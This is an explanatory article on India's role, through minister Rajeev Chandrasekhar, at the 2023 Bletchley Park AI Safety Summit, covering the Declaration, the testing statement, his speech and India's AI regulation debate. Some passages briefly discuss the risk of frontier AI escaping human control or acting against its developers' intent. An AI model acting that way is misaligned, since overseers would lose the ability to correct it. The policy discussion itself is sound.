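# Rajeev Chandrasekhar and India at the Bletchley Park AI Safety Summit, 2023

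## What was the Bletchley summit, and what did India sign there?

Rajeev Chandrasekhar represented India at the first AI Safety Summit, a meeting of governments, AI companies and researchers at Bletchley Park in England on 1 and 2 November 2023. He was then Minister of State for Electronics and Information Technology, a junior ministerial post. On the first day, India, 27 other countries and the European Union agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, a non-binding statement about the risks of AI and how governments would cooperate on them. India had no AI law at the time, and its government had told Parliament in April that it was not considering one.

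### The summit and its guests

The British Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, convened the summit. He had agreed the idea with US President Joe Biden in June 2023, according to Silicon UK's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). Sunak argued that AI was developing at unprecedented speed, and that countries could have the benefits only if they dealt with the risks. The summit's purpose was to identify next steps for the safe development of "frontier AI", according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023).

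Much of the Declaration depends on the term "frontier AI". *Frontier AI*, the UK government's background paper for the summit, defined it as general-purpose models that can do a wide variety of tasks and that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. This definition sets no fixed threshold, so the frontier moves up whenever the best models improve. In October 2023 the term chiefly meant the large language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard. These could write fluent prose and working code and score highly on school exams, but they regularly stated falsehoods with confidence and, as autonomous agents, often got stuck in loops. The Declaration uses the term slightly more broadly than the paper, to include specialised systems whose capabilities could cause harm.

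About 150 people attended. The guest list of 31 October, the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), includes 27 governments besides the host, companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Tencent, several dozen universities and campaign groups, and bodies such as the United Nations. The Indian government was on the list, but no Indian company, university or campaign group was.

Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit* reported that trade unions and civil society organisations called the summit a missed opportunity, partly because they thought it focused too much on speculative future dangers and too little on harms already happening. The British chair recorded a milder version of this dispute among participants, who differed over which risks should come first.

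### Chandrasekhar's office and India's place in GPAI

Chandrasekhar was a junior minister for skill development and entrepreneurship and at the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), which leads on AI policy in India. His senior at MeitY, cabinet minister Ashwini Vaishnaw, had given Parliament the April statement on AI legislation, as Editorji reported in *Indian Government prioritises responsible AI practices over regulation* (2023).

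Chandrasekhar cited India's role in another institution, the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), as a reason for other countries to listen to India on AI. He said on the second day that India had taken a leadership stand "in its capacity as the chair" of GPAI, according to IndiaAI (2023), the Indian government's AI portal. India was a founding member of GPAI, which dates from 2020 and brings governments together with companies, international organisations and experts to promote what its members call responsible AI. Its working groups cover responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation, according to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications in *Holding GPAI Summit 2022 in Japan* (2022).

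The title of chair was premature, because India was not yet leading GPAI when Chandrasekhar spoke. By the Indian government's own account, in Digital India's *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence*, India was incoming chair in 2023 and became lead chair only in 2024. The loose usage dated back at least to November 2022, when an Indian government statement announced that India would take over the chair and that Chandrasekhar would travel to Tokyo for a symbolic handover. The same statement, which Outlook Business carried in *India To Take Over Chair Of Global Partnership On AI For 2022-23* (2022), gave Japan as lead chair for 2022–23. The British hosts were more careful and wrote of India's "upcoming Chairmanship". India still had some claim to standing, since GPAI's members had chosen it with more than two-thirds of first-preference votes and it was about to host the body's December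 summit.

### What the Declaration contains

The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) is ten paragraphs and two bullet points long. It begins with the benefits of AI, then turns to the risks of systems already used in daily life, including in housing, employment, health and justice. The governments list bias, privacy, transparency, accountability and human oversight among the issues that need attention, and warn about manipulated and deceptive content.

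The Declaration is more specific about frontier AI and describes two ways it might cause substantial harm. People might deliberately misuse a powerful model, or they might lose control of one because it doesn't do what they intended (the Declaration's phrase is "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent"). The governments were "especially concerned" about cybersecurity, biotechnology, and frontier systems that amplify disinformation. They saw potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or not. They were worried partly because nobody fully understood what the models could do, which made their behaviour hard to predict. The Declaration presents these harms as possible but doesn't estimate how likely they are.

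The Declaration does not mention military AI. The British chair noted that some participants raised it as a further risk, though it was not the main subject on either day.

The governments affirmed that those developing frontier AI have a "particularly strong responsibility" for its safety, which they should meet through safety testing, evaluations and other suitable measures. They also encouraged everyone involved to be open about plans to measure, monitor and reduce dangerous capabilities. The *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration* from Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) welcomed both passages and observed that the burden falls mainly on rich technology companies and the countries that house them. Seven companies had published safety policies at Britain's request just before the summit: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and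 OpenAI. The most demanding passage in the declaration therefore applied largely to firms based outside India.

The governments set themselves a two-part agenda. The first part was to identify AI safety risks of shared concern and build a common, evidence-based scientific understanding of them as capabilities grow. The second was for each country to build its own "risk-based policies", along with better ways of evaluating models, tools for safety testing, more openness from private developers and more expertise in government. Countries would collaborate "as appropriate", and their approaches might differ with "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks", a phrase that appears twice in the text.

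How much of this binds anyone, even politically, depends on the verbs.

| Verb | What the governments attached it to |
|---|---|
| Resolve | Working together through existing forums; sustaining and widening cooperation on frontier risks; supporting an international research network; continuing dialogue and safety research |
| Affirm | That AI should be safe, human-centric, trustworthy and responsible; that understanding frontier risks is urgent; that frontier developers carry a particularly strong responsibility |
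| Recognise | That countries should consider a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to governance and regulation; that national approaches may differ |
| Encourage | Transparency and accountability about plans to deal with harmful capabilities |
| Note | The relevance of cooperating on common principles and codes of conduct |

"Resolve" is the only one of these verbs that commits a government to act, and each time the commitment is to cooperate, talk or support research. To affirm is to state a belief. The passage on domestic policy falls between the two. The governments wrote that their agenda "will focus on" building risk-based policies, which states a plan but sets no deadline or minimum content. Since a policy need not be a law, a country could carry out this plan with guidelines, a testing body or voluntary standards.

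The Declaration did not legally require India or any other country to pass an AI law, and governments could cite it in support of either regulating or waiting. Several participants at the summit suggested that voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal or regulatory footing, and the British chair listed this among the "more ambitious policies" for later meetings. He also recorded that many participants thought countries could make their rules work together without making them uniform.

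By signing the declaration, India accepted that the most capable AI models could do catastrophic harm and agreed to a plan for policies that match the risk. Other governments or Indian critics could cite these commitments in argument, but could not enforce them in court.

### What "signing" meant

The published Bletchley Declaration has no signatures. It ends with a list that includes India, under the words "The countries represented were". Most accounts say that countries "signed" it, and a British minister told Parliament that 28 governments had done so, in the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), but it is more accurate to say that they endorsed or agreed to it. On the day, the UK government's *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023) described countries as "endorsing" the Declaration and gave India as an example. IndiaAI wrote that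 all the participating nations "agreed to" the text. The Hitavada's *Sunak hails Bletchley Declaration to tackle risks from AI; India endorses pact* (2023) also reported an endorsement, with Chandrasekhar representing India.

The Declaration's wording also indicates that it is not legally binding. Hill (2024), in *'Good' or 'bad' practices on the types of provisions*, a treaty lawyer's guide to non-binding agreements, lists the words that distinguish such texts from treaties. Treaties have parties that "shall" do things and "undertake" obligations, and they enter into force, while non-binding texts have participants that "will" do things, and refer to intentions and commitments. The Declaration does not use the words "shall", "undertake" or "obligation", and it has no clause on entry into force or disputes. Unlike some texts Hill cites, it does not expressly disclaim legal effect, so its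 status rests on its wording, but that wording leaves little doubt. O'Keeffe (2023), in *The Bletchley Declaration*, written for lawyers shortly after the summit, called it voluntary and non-binding.

Joining required little formality, and in November 2023 attending the summit was nearly the same as endorsing the text. New Zealand was on the guest list of 31 October, but RNZ reported in *A.I safety commitment signed by 29 countries, NZ not present at summit* (2023) that it had not signed because nobody represented it at the meeting. A year later its technology minister, Judith Collins, announced that the government was joining, in a release that Scoop published as *NZ Joins UK Initiative For AI Safety*, and British officials added a line beneath the original list.

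Reports differ on the number of countries involved. RNZ reported 29 countries plus the EU. O'Keeffe gave 27, including the EU. Business Standard's *Rajeev Chandrasekhar to bring India's perspective to UK's AI Safety Summit* also gave 27 as the number of countries at the summit, which would match the guest list without the host. The Declaration lists 28 countries, including India and the United Kingdom, plus the European Union.

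### The separate statement on testing

A second document, easily confused with the first, came out of Bletchley on 2 November and covers the testing of new AI models before and after their release. Sunak said that until then only the companies had tested the safety of their models, and that governments should not rely on them to "mark their own homework" (UK government, *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, 2023).

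The statement, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), gives more practical detail than the Declaration. Governments accepted a growing role in seeing that outside evaluators test frontier models developed in their countries, especially for dangers to national security and public safety. They planned to invest in their own testing capacity, work towards shared methods and standards, and exchange staff. Like the Declaration, the statement only declared intentions, and it qualified them with phrases such as "depending on their circumstances".

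Ten countries and the EU backed it: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Ten companies joined them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. India and 17 other countries that had joined the Declaration the day before, including China, are not on the list.

On the second day, Sunak met a small group of governments, companies and experts while his technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, reconvened ministers from the wider group, according to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit day 1 and 2 programme* (2023). The testing plan was on the agenda for Sunak's meeting, and The National's *Rishi Sunak to lead talks at first AI Safety Summit* (2023) did not list India among the governments expected there. Chandrasekhar was at the ministers' round tables during the testing talks. Neither the statement nor the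 press release explains how the hosts chose the smaller group or whether India wanted a place in it.

Some later summaries blur the distinction. In an update to Parliament, for instance, the British minister credited "an unprecedented range of attendees" with a set of measures that included the testing agreement, which could suggest that all 28 countries had joined it. On the scientific side, India did join the other countries present in welcoming a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, with an advisory panel from the participating countries.

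India may still have benefited from the testing statement. The governments behind it planned to share test results, when it was safe to do so, with other countries where a model would be used, and to consider helping developing countries build their own testing capacity. India could have qualified to receive both the results and the help.

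## What did Chandrasekhar say and do at Bletchley?

Chandrasekhar set out India's position in the opening plenary on 1 November. He argued that social media had turned toxic because governments had regulated the internet too late, and that they shouldn't repeat the mistake with AI. Over the two days he also joined two ministerial sessions and met ministers from four countries. Back in Delhi on 3 November, he gave more weight to the danger that governments might regulate AI too heavily.

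### Four versions of one speech

No full transcript of Chandrasekhar's speech seems to be public, nor does a text from the Press Information Bureau, the Indian government's press office. The US government did publish its minister's prepared text, *Remarks by Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo at the AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). The Independent's *Speakers address global AI summit at Bletchley Park* has video from the first day, which may include Chandrasekhar.

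Any reconstruction of the speech therefore relies mainly on reports by three Indian news agencies. ThePrint's *India looks at AI with prism of openness, safety, trust and accountability* (2023) carries ANI's report, DT Next's *We should not let AI spread misinformation* (2023) carries IANS's, and Daily Excelsior's *UK PM Rishi Sunak hails 'landmark' Bletchley Declaration* carries PTI's. A fourth version, Keekli's *AI Safety Summit 2023*, reads like an official press release, though the site doesn't label it as one. The four agree on the substance, but some of the differences in their wording matter.

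| Point | ANI | IANS | PTI | Apparent official release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What spread on social media | Toxicity, misinformation and "weaponisation" | The same three | Not reported | Toxicity and misinformation only |
| Whose accountability for user harm should increase | "those who use the platform" | "platforms" | Not reported | Not reported |
| What platforms and innovators should demonstrate | "accountability and uphold the law" | "accountability and the law" | "accountability under law" | Accountability, as a general principle |

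Read literally, ANI's wording on user harm would make users answerable for it. That is probably a transcription error, since IANS reported him as speaking of platforms, and on the second day he called for "accountability for platforms". On the last point, PTI's wording is the most likely of the three to be accurate, because it is the only one that is easy to understand and he used nearly the same phrase in December, when he said that platforms "have to be accountable under law" (Storyboard18).

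### AI as an opportunity

Much of the speech was about growth. Chandrasekhar called AI "the next big opportunity" and said that India's digital economy was growing two and a half to three times faster than the rest of its GDP. He said AI would be a "kinetic enabler" of that growth. He didn't define the phrase, but he seems to have meant that AI would speed the growth up. He used it again two months later in an article for the Indian government's MyGov site, *Hon'able Minister of State Shri. Rajeev Chandrasekhar on governing AI* (2024). There he put the digital economy at 11 per cent of GDP, up from 4.5 per cent in 2014, and expected it to reach 20 per cent by 2026. He also wrote that he had long been enthusiastic about AI. More than 30 years earlier he had written a master's thesis on it, in which he tried to train a robotic arm. He said very little came of the work, and he went on to design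 chips at Intel.

Chandrasekhar told the plenary that India looked at AI through a prism of "openness, safety, trust and accountability". On the second day he tied safety and trust to users and accountability to platforms, which gives some idea of what he thought platforms owed users. What he meant by openness is less clear. Participants at the summit were arguing about whether developers should release powerful models openly, and none of the reports shows whether he was taking a side or just describing India's attitude to new technology.

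He also objected to the phrase "AI for good", which he said he didn't understand. "Is there an AI for bad?" he asked, according to ThePrint. Yet the announcement of his visit, which India Education Diary carried as *Minister Rajeev Chandrasekhar to participate in two-day "AI Safety Summit 2023"* (2023), had named "AI for Good" as the theme of his talks with other ministers. The UK government's programme for that day also ended with a panel of the same name, on AI in education.

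Chandrasekhar probably meant that AI should serve good purposes by default. Labelling some projects "AI for good" could suggest that other AI needs no such purpose, or that it is suspect. Taken literally, his question has an easy answer, because people can use AI to do harm, and he went on to warn about that kind of harm from social media. He said that the future of technology "must always be for the good", an aspiration that left open how governments should deal with developers or users who don't share it.

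### The lesson of social media

The central argument of the speech has four steps:

1. For 10 to 15 years, governments allowed innovation to get ahead of regulation.
2. That exposed the internet, and social media in particular, to toxicity, misinformation and weaponisation.
3. AI could go the same way.
4. Governments should therefore keep regulation from falling behind again, and build a framework in which platforms and innovators are accountable under the law for harm to users.

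Chandrasekhar stated all of these more or less outright except the third, which he assumed. He had made that connection at a conference on India's G20 presidency, where he said that AI could take misinformation to another level, according to NDTV's *AI Is Kinetic Energy, But There Are Risks*.

The second step is a causal claim, and he offered no evidence for it in the passages that the agencies reported. In December he said that social media had produced toxicity and crime "notwithstanding any country having great rules and laws". If countries with good laws suffered the same harms, late regulation can't be the whole explanation. He argued that national rules were not enough because online services cross borders, so he wanted a global framework rather than an American, European or Indian one.

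That helps to explain why he also spent part of the Bletchley speech on who should make the rules. He said the Indian Prime Minister, Narendra Modi, had argued for years that a "coalition of nations", not just one or two countries, should shape technology and the institutions that regulate it. According to what appears to be the official release, he added that this work should be "less episodic and much more sustained". This point was reported more widely than the rest of the speech. The San Juan Daily Star, a Puerto Rican newspaper, used it to illustrate the concern that a few countries were building the leading AI systems while the effects would be global.

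Chandrasekhar was less clear about which nations would be in the coalition. On the second day he spoke of "like-minded countries" and of agreement among "democratic nations", a narrower group than the one at Bletchley, which included China and Saudi Arabia. A coalition of democracies could agree on rules more easily, but it would leave out China, one of the main countries developing AI.

### What "weaponisation" meant

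Chandrasekhar used "weaponisation" to mean the hostile use of the internet through social media, not AI-guided weapons or the use of AI to design biological ones. In both agency reports that include the word, he was describing what governments already "see on the internet today". On the second day he referred to "the internet's weaponization in the past" just after mentioning deepfakes and disinformation, according to India Education Diary's *India Asserts Strong Commitment to AI Safety and Accountability* (2023). He did not name a culprit or a case in his published remarks from either day, so it isn't clear whether he had foreign governments, extremists or domestic political groups in mind.

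He may have applied the word to AI itself soon afterwards. Top Stories' *Artificial intelligence shouldn't be vilified or banned entirely* (2023), an anonymous blog post that appears to rework a Moneycontrol report, reports that he listed the weaponisation of AI among the harms for countries to discuss in December. This is weak evidence, and the post doesn't explain what he meant, but it is a reason not to claim that he used the word only for social media.

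### How far the analogy holds

The comparison with social media works best for deepfakes and disinformation. AI provides better tools for making them, but they still spread largely through the same platforms, which can label them or take them down. Chandrasekhar said that more than 800 million Indians were online and that the country had already seen "very real harms" from deepfakes and disinformation. The UK government's *Roundtable Chairs' Summaries, 2 November* (2023) records that ministers in one of the sessions he attended discussed how AI makes disinformation easier to produce, more realistic and more plentiful, just before a year with many elections.

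Participants in the roundtable on misuse thought that models such as GPT-4 made it slightly easier for unskilled attackers to design biological or chemical weapons, and expected the danger to grow, according to the UK government's *Roundtable Chairs' Summaries, 1 November* (2023). An attacker could use a model this way without posting anything on a platform, and the victims need not be users of any AI service. Holding a company accountable afterwards might deter carelessness, but it would come too late for the people harmed. Governments would need to know what a model can do before its release, especially if it is released openly, because, as another roundtable noted, nobody can withdraw an open model after it turns out to have dangerous capabilities.

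Loss of control is even less like Chandrasekhar's example, because weaponisation requires someone with hostile intentions, while the worry here is that a system might act in ways nobody intended. Participants in the roundtable on this subject thought the systems of 2023 were fairly easy to control, but that there was too little evidence to rule out an existential threat from future ones. Arguably, much of the damage from social media was unintended too, since the companies didn't set out to spread misinformation, but they could still change their products once they saw the results. The fear about advanced AI is that developers might lose that ability.

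Chandrasekhar's general lesson, that governments should act before harm is widespread, still holds despite these objections. It may apply even more strongly to extreme risks, because governments had 10 to 15 years to learn from social media but might not get a second chance after a catastrophe. But his remedy, holding platforms accountable for user harm, transfers badly to those risks. It is a reasonable response to deepfakes, but it gives little guidance on how to test a model for biological dangers or keep control of an autonomous system.

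Participants in another summit roundtable, on what scientists should do, drew a different lesson from the internet's history. According to the UK government's summaries of 1 November, Angela McLean, the British government's chief scientific adviser, who chaired the discussion, summed up by warning against the concentration of power seen there. Chandrasekhar's call for a coalition of nations raised a similar concern, though he was talking about power over the rules, not the companies' market power.

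### The rest of his programme

Before the summit, the Indian government announced that Chandrasekhar would join the first day's roundtable on misuse, which covered biological and cyber risks. Those subjects went well beyond the social media harms in his speech, but there is no good evidence of what he said at the roundtable, or even that he attended. On 1 November, ThePrint still described his participation as upcoming, and the Indian account of the second day doesn't mention it. The roundtable's chair, the Canadian minister François-Philippe Champagne, attributed no remarks to any government, including India's, in his summary. The organisers also kept the press out of the roundtables, as Computer Weekly reported.

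According to IndiaAI, Chandrasekhar took part in two ministerial sessions on the second day, both titled "Creating actions and next steps for future collaboration", and Abhishek Singh, the head of India's National e-Governance Division, also attended the event. Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, chaired the session on frontier risks, disinformation and elections. She and James Cleverly, the foreign secretary, chaired the session on opportunities, where Chandrasekhar spoke about using AI to improve public services.

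The announcement had also said that he would give India's view on disinformation and electoral security. He talked about deepfakes and disinformation that day, but the Indian account doesn't say in which session, and it doesn't quote him on elections. The British summary says only about elections that "some ministers" were worried. It also records the point that future cooperation should draw on existing bodies such as GPAI, which suited India. Chandrasekhar invited all the countries present to GPAI's December summit in Delhi.

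He held four bilateral meetings, and the details of what he discussed come from the Indian side.

- **Ireland:** On the first day he met Dara Calleary, a junior minister for trade promotion and digital affairs, and they discussed opportunities in AI.
- **United Kingdom:** He and Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI and intellectual property, talked about user harm from AI and promised to work together on it in the following months.
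- **Australia:** With Ed Husic, the industry and science minister, the conversation was mostly about skilled workers, semiconductors, cybersecurity and other critical technologies. Chandrasekhar also praised the contribution of Indian migrants to Australia's workforce.
- **Netherlands:** He told Alexandra van Huffelen, the minister for digitalisation, that democracies needed to agree on the "do's and don'ts" of AI or they would be left "playing catch-up", as Inc42 (2023) also reported. He wanted an institutional framework between countries that would set guardrails for platforms.

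The Dutch meeting was closest to the argument of his speech, and van Huffelen was receptive. After the first day's roundtables she told reporters that governments needed to regulate as fast as they could and that she didn't want voluntary commitments to be "the endgame". She was responding to what AI companies had told her about their own models, while Chandrasekhar was still speaking mainly about platforms. As far as the Indian accounts show, none of the four meetings produced a published agreement.

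### The briefing in Delhi

On 3 November, Chandrasekhar told reporters in Delhi that India had warned the summit against demonising technology so much that governments "regulate it out of existence", according to DT Next's *After UK, India summit to pave the way for global framework*. He said this would also be a theme of the GPAI summit. Das (2023), in the Indian newspaper Mint's *Don't demonize AI, says minister after UK summit*, reported that the GPAI meeting would build on the ideas Chandrasekhar had presented in Britain.

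The surviving reports of the plenary speech don't include this warning. He may have given it in a closed session, or in a part of the speech that the agencies left out. His account had grown sharper by December, when he said he had told the summit it was making a mistake and "creating a narrative that is demonising AI". That would have been a pointed criticism of the British hosts, who had built the event around the dangers of frontier models, but no report from Bletchley confirms it.

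The Delhi remarks changed the emphasis but didn't contradict the speech. At the same briefing, Chandrasekhar repeated that "innovation must not get ahead of regulation". A government can hold both views if it wants early but light rules. Participants in the summit's roundtable on national policy had gone further, arguing that regulation and innovation don't conflict because product safety laws and supervised trials can encourage innovation. The difficulty is deciding how much regulation is enough, and in reports of the briefing Chandrasekhar gave no example of a rule that would go too far.

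## How did his remarks fit India's 2023 position of not regulating AI?

At Bletchley, Chandrasekhar said that regulation should keep up with innovation. Seven months earlier, his government had told Parliament that it was not considering a law on AI. Most of the record suggests that the government's position had not changed, although some Indian commentators concluded that it had. The government meant to act against harm to people online, largely under existing laws, and to leave AI development alone. Ministers did change how they talked about regulation during 2023, but mostly before the summit.

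### What ministers said from April to December

In April 2023 an MP, Shyam Singh Yadav, asked whether the government would take steps to regulate AI. Vaishnaw answered in writing on 5 April that the government was "not considering bringing a law or regulating the growth of artificial intelligence", according to Deccan Herald. Inc42's *Despite Concerns And Risks, No Plans To Regulate AI* reported that a few days earlier Sridhar Vembu, the head of the Indian software company Zoho, had asked the government to regulate AI immediately.

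Vaishnaw acknowledged risks from AI, listing bias, privacy violations, a lack of transparency and unclear responsibility for harm, and said that government agencies had begun to standardise responsible practices. But he treated AI mainly as a way to improve public services and help businesses grow, and described the computing facilities that the government was building for researchers and start-ups. Chandrasekhar, answering a separate question about ChatGPT on the same day, said that such models had made significant progress but still faced many challenges.

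Around the same time, MeitY published an outline of a Digital India Act to replace the Information Technology Act of 2000, India's main internet law. Mohanty and Sahu (2024) point out in *India's Advance on AI Regulation*, a study for the think tank Carnegie India, that the outline mentioned the "regulation of high-risk AI systems". So Vaishnaw's ministry was proposing to regulate some AI systems through a broader law while he was ruling out an AI law.

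Chandrasekhar explained the proposal at public consultations. At one in Mumbai, apparently in May, he said the government would regulate AI "through the prism of user harm", according to *New Tech to Face Regulation Wall in User Harm Cases*, a Financial Express report. The bill would specify no-go areas, but the government did not intend to ban any innovation unless it was linked to user harm. Businessworld's *MoS Chandrasekhar Says AI Will Be Regulated Only To Prevent User Harm*, which seems to cover the same event, adds that he was not a "big fan" of regulating emerging technologies. He expected industry regulators, such as the central bank, to add their own safeguards.

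He repeated the formula on 9 June, at an event celebrating the Modi government's nine years in office. "We will regulate it through the prism of user harm," he said of AI, according to a PTI report carried by Udayavani, *Govt will regulate AI, other tech from perspective of harm* (2023). Accounts differ on whom he was warning. *India Will Regulate AI, Says MoS Rajeev Chandrasekhar* (Jose, 2023) quotes him as saying, "Either AI will mitigate user harm or they will not be allowed to operate," which sounds like a threat to ban AI systems. In PTI's version, platforms must reduce harm if they want to operate in India, and the odd "they" in Jose's quotation suggests that he meant platforms there too.

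He also said that India would regulate AI as it would Web3 (online services built on blockchains) or any other emerging technology (Aulakh, 2023, *India to regulate AI for user protection*, Mint). In other words, he didn't think AI needed its own regulatory regime.

Chandrasekhar used the same concept in his Bletchley speech in November. According to ThePrint, he called for a "new regime" with more accountability for user harm, whether caused by AI or "the broader larger internet".

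Five weeks later, MPs asked him whether the government was considering any policy on the use of AI and global rules for it. In his written answer of 6 December (Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, *Problems Arising by the Use of AI*, 2023), he wrote that India needed a framework that would encourage growth and innovation, with "guardrails for ethical & safe use". He then pointed to existing laws: the new Digital Personal Data Protection Act, the Information Technology Act, and the IT Rules for online platforms made under it. He described the Information Technology Act and the IT Rules as an established framework for protecting users from harm. He announced no AI law and mentioned neither the Digital India Act nor the Bletchley Declaration.

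### The case for a shift

The claim that Bletchley marked a change of policy appears most plainly in study notes for India's civil service exams. Vajiram & Ravi's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit 2023* describes Chandrasekhar's speech as a "stamp of approval at the highest level" on a shift away from the April position. *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit 2023* by Drishti IAS, a rival coaching company, went further, stating that India had moved to "actively formulating regulations".

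Vajiram & Ravi's summary credits an article in Firstpost, and Drishti IAS's credits an Indian Express explainer on the Declaration. But claims that India's position had shifted predate the summit. In August, Modi had called for a global framework for "ethical" AI at the B20, the G20's business forum. Vajiram & Ravi's *Global Framework on Expansion of Ethical AI Tools* describes that speech as a shift in almost the same words, and credits an Indian Express article whose headline announced a "shift in Indian govt's stance". Digital Watch's *Indian PM Modi advocates global AI framework* similarly describes the government as moving away from non-intervention.

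In *Why India can afford to wait and watch before regulating AI*, published by Udayavani on 2 August 2023, Anurag Mehra of the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay had already called Chandrasekhar's user-harm statement a "U-turn" from the April position. If the position did shift, it had done so by June, and at Bletchley Chandrasekhar was repeating the new position to a foreign audience. He was also a junior minister, so "the highest level" is an exaggeration.

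There is some evidence that India's position shifted. In April, Vaishnaw said the government was not considering regulating AI's growth, but by June Chandrasekhar was saying "we will regulate". The telecoms regulator had recommended a statutory authority to regulate AI according to risk. In December, Modi told the GPAI summit that a global framework should include protocols for testing and deploying "high-risk or frontier AI tools", according to PMIndia's *PM's address at the inauguration of GPAI Summit 2023* (2023). Testing frontier models goes well beyond holding platforms responsible for the content they host.

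None of this was a decision to legislate, however. The regulator could only make recommendations, and Modi was talking about international rules. The Digital India Act was the best evidence that the government was working on regulations, but it was still an outline. By 2024 MeitY was also considering amending the existing Act as a quicker option, according to Mohanty and Sahu.

In a written reply to Parliament in December, Chandrasekhar listed AI's risks almost word for word as Vaishnaw had in his own written reply in April. Both men then cited the same papers on responsible AI from NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank. In his next sentence, Vaishnaw denied that the government was considering a law. Chandrasekhar left that sentence out and wrote about GPAI instead. He may have wanted to keep the option of a law open. But the MPs had asked about a plan or policy, not specifically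 about a law, so he may simply have had no reason to repeat the denial.

### The case for continuity

Vaishnaw's April statement was narrower than the headlines about it. He said the government wouldn't regulate the *growth* of AI, which left it free to act when someone used AI to hurt people. Chandrasekhar's user-harm approach is consistent with that position. In June he called it a "new philosophy" but dated it to 2014, when Modi came to power. He didn't present it as a response to ChatGPT or as a reversal.

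The strongest evidence for this reading is Chandrasekhar's formal reply to Parliament in December, soon after the summit. The question invited him to announce any new policy, and he responded by citing existing law. Mohanty and Sahu report that a senior MeitY official described the same approach, saying the government was looking at regulating AI's applications "instead of trying to regulate" the technology.

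The Bletchley Declaration didn't require India to change its position, since it was not binding and allowed for policies short of legislation. Carnegie Endowment (2024) published an argument that India could meet the safety needs set out in the Declaration without domestic regulation if it built an AI institute or something similar.

Later statements also suggest that India's position did not shift decisively in 2023. In December 2024, Vaishnaw was only "open to the idea" of an AI law and said it would need a lot of consensus, according to The Pioneer's *Modi Govt believes in democratising technology* (2024). In June 2026 he said that India needed one, which IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* (2026) still treated as apparently contradicting the government's earlier stance.

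The continuity reading makes the government look more coherent than it was. Mohanty and Sahu, who interviewed senior officials, found that it had "oscillated" between a hands-off approach and a more interventionist one since 2022. They attributed this to disagreement inside the government. MeitY favoured a light touch, while some officials elsewhere wanted more regulation, and one who helped to frame AI policy thought MeitY was not doing enough about the risks. On this account, the April denial and the Digital India Act outline could appear at about the same time because the government had not settled how far to regulate AI.

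The government's actions in 2023 are still better described as continuity than as a shift, because it neither passed nor introduced an AI law. Its rhetoric did shift between April and June, and perhaps so did what it was willing to support internationally. Bletchley itself changed little, although the Declaration India joined there went further on frontier AI than anything in its domestic policy.

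### Keeping pace without regulating too much

Chandrasekhar wanted regulation to keep pace with innovation, but he warned against regulating technology "out of existence". He tried to reconcile the two by aiming rules at harm instead of technology. Companies could build what they liked, and the state would step in where a product hurt its users. One advantage is that a rule against, say, fraudulent impersonation doesn't need rewriting whenever a better model comes out.

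Regulation based on harm may come too late. A legal expert quoted by Mohanty and Sahu argued that AI regulation should be based on risk instead, "because the harm has already occurred" by the time a harm-based rule applies. Risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity, so a government can act on it in advance. If regulators wait for victims, innovation has already got ahead of them, as Chandrasekhar said had happened with social media. The exam notes blurred this distinction by describing India's approach as "risk-based, user-harm", while the Declaration mentions only "risk-based policies".

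Chandrasekhar could have replied that his guardrails and no-go areas would apply before anyone was hurt. That is a good answer in principle, but these measures were to be part of the Digital India Act, which remained a proposal, and he gave few details of what would be off limits.

Some Indian critics doubted that a single comprehensive law could keep up with technology. Ikigai Law's *Why the paternalistic approach to Digital India Act needs to change* objects to a "regulate-and-forget" approach, in which a law falls behind the technology it covers, and recommends smaller, experimental steps that regulators can revise. Mehra also worried that a comprehensive law would soon be out of date. He advised India to watch how Europe and the United States fared, list the specific harms India might face, and deal with those through existing agencies or narrow rules. The government did something close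 to this, but the approach is hard to reconcile with the lesson Chandrasekhar drew from social media.

His call for a global framework also eased the tension, because he could urge governments to act while India held off on regulating AI at home. But international frameworks usually rely on national authorities to enforce them against companies, so India would probably have needed domestic rules eventually.

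### A deepfake and a dangerous model

Two imaginary cases from late 2023 show how far India's existing laws reached. In the first, someone posts a deepfake video of an Indian politician on a social network. In the second, a company in India trains a model that could help someone make a biological weapon.

Indian law had a fairly clear way of dealing with the deepfake. Section 79 of the Information Technology Act protects platforms from liability for what their users post only if they meet certain conditions. Chandrasekhar complained in June that the section had given big technology companies "a free run", and said his government had brought in rules to make them accountable. Under the IT Rules, platforms had to remove certain kinds of unlawful content after a valid complaint or order, and those that ignored their duties risked losing section 79 protection. MeitY also sent platforms an advisory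 about deepfakes in November 2023.

The law did not need to define AI for this, because a convincing fake made by hand could cause the same harm. Many people might see the video before the platform took it down, and the platform might never find every copy. But the victim could complain, and the platform could remove the video and faced a penalty if it failed to act. Chandrasekhar usually had this kind of case in mind when he talked about user harm.

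The company training the dangerous model hasn't posted anything or hurt anyone. It isn't hosting other people's content, so the takedown rules don't apply. The data protection law might matter if the company trained on personal data, but that law is about privacy, and a model could be dangerous without containing personal data. Ordinary criminal law could apply to someone who tried to build the weapon. But none of the three sets of rules that Chandrasekhar listed in December required the company to test the model for dangerous capabilities, tell the government about them or delay its release.

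The company's legal position would be less certain if it then offered the model to the public as a chatbot. The Information Technology Act divides online services into intermediaries, which carry other people's content, and publishers. Generative AI doesn't fit neatly into either group, and a lawyer told Mohanty and Sahu that the definitions were "being stretched too thin". A chatbot produces the text itself, but only in response to what a user asks, so it's unclear whether section 79 should protect the company that runs it.

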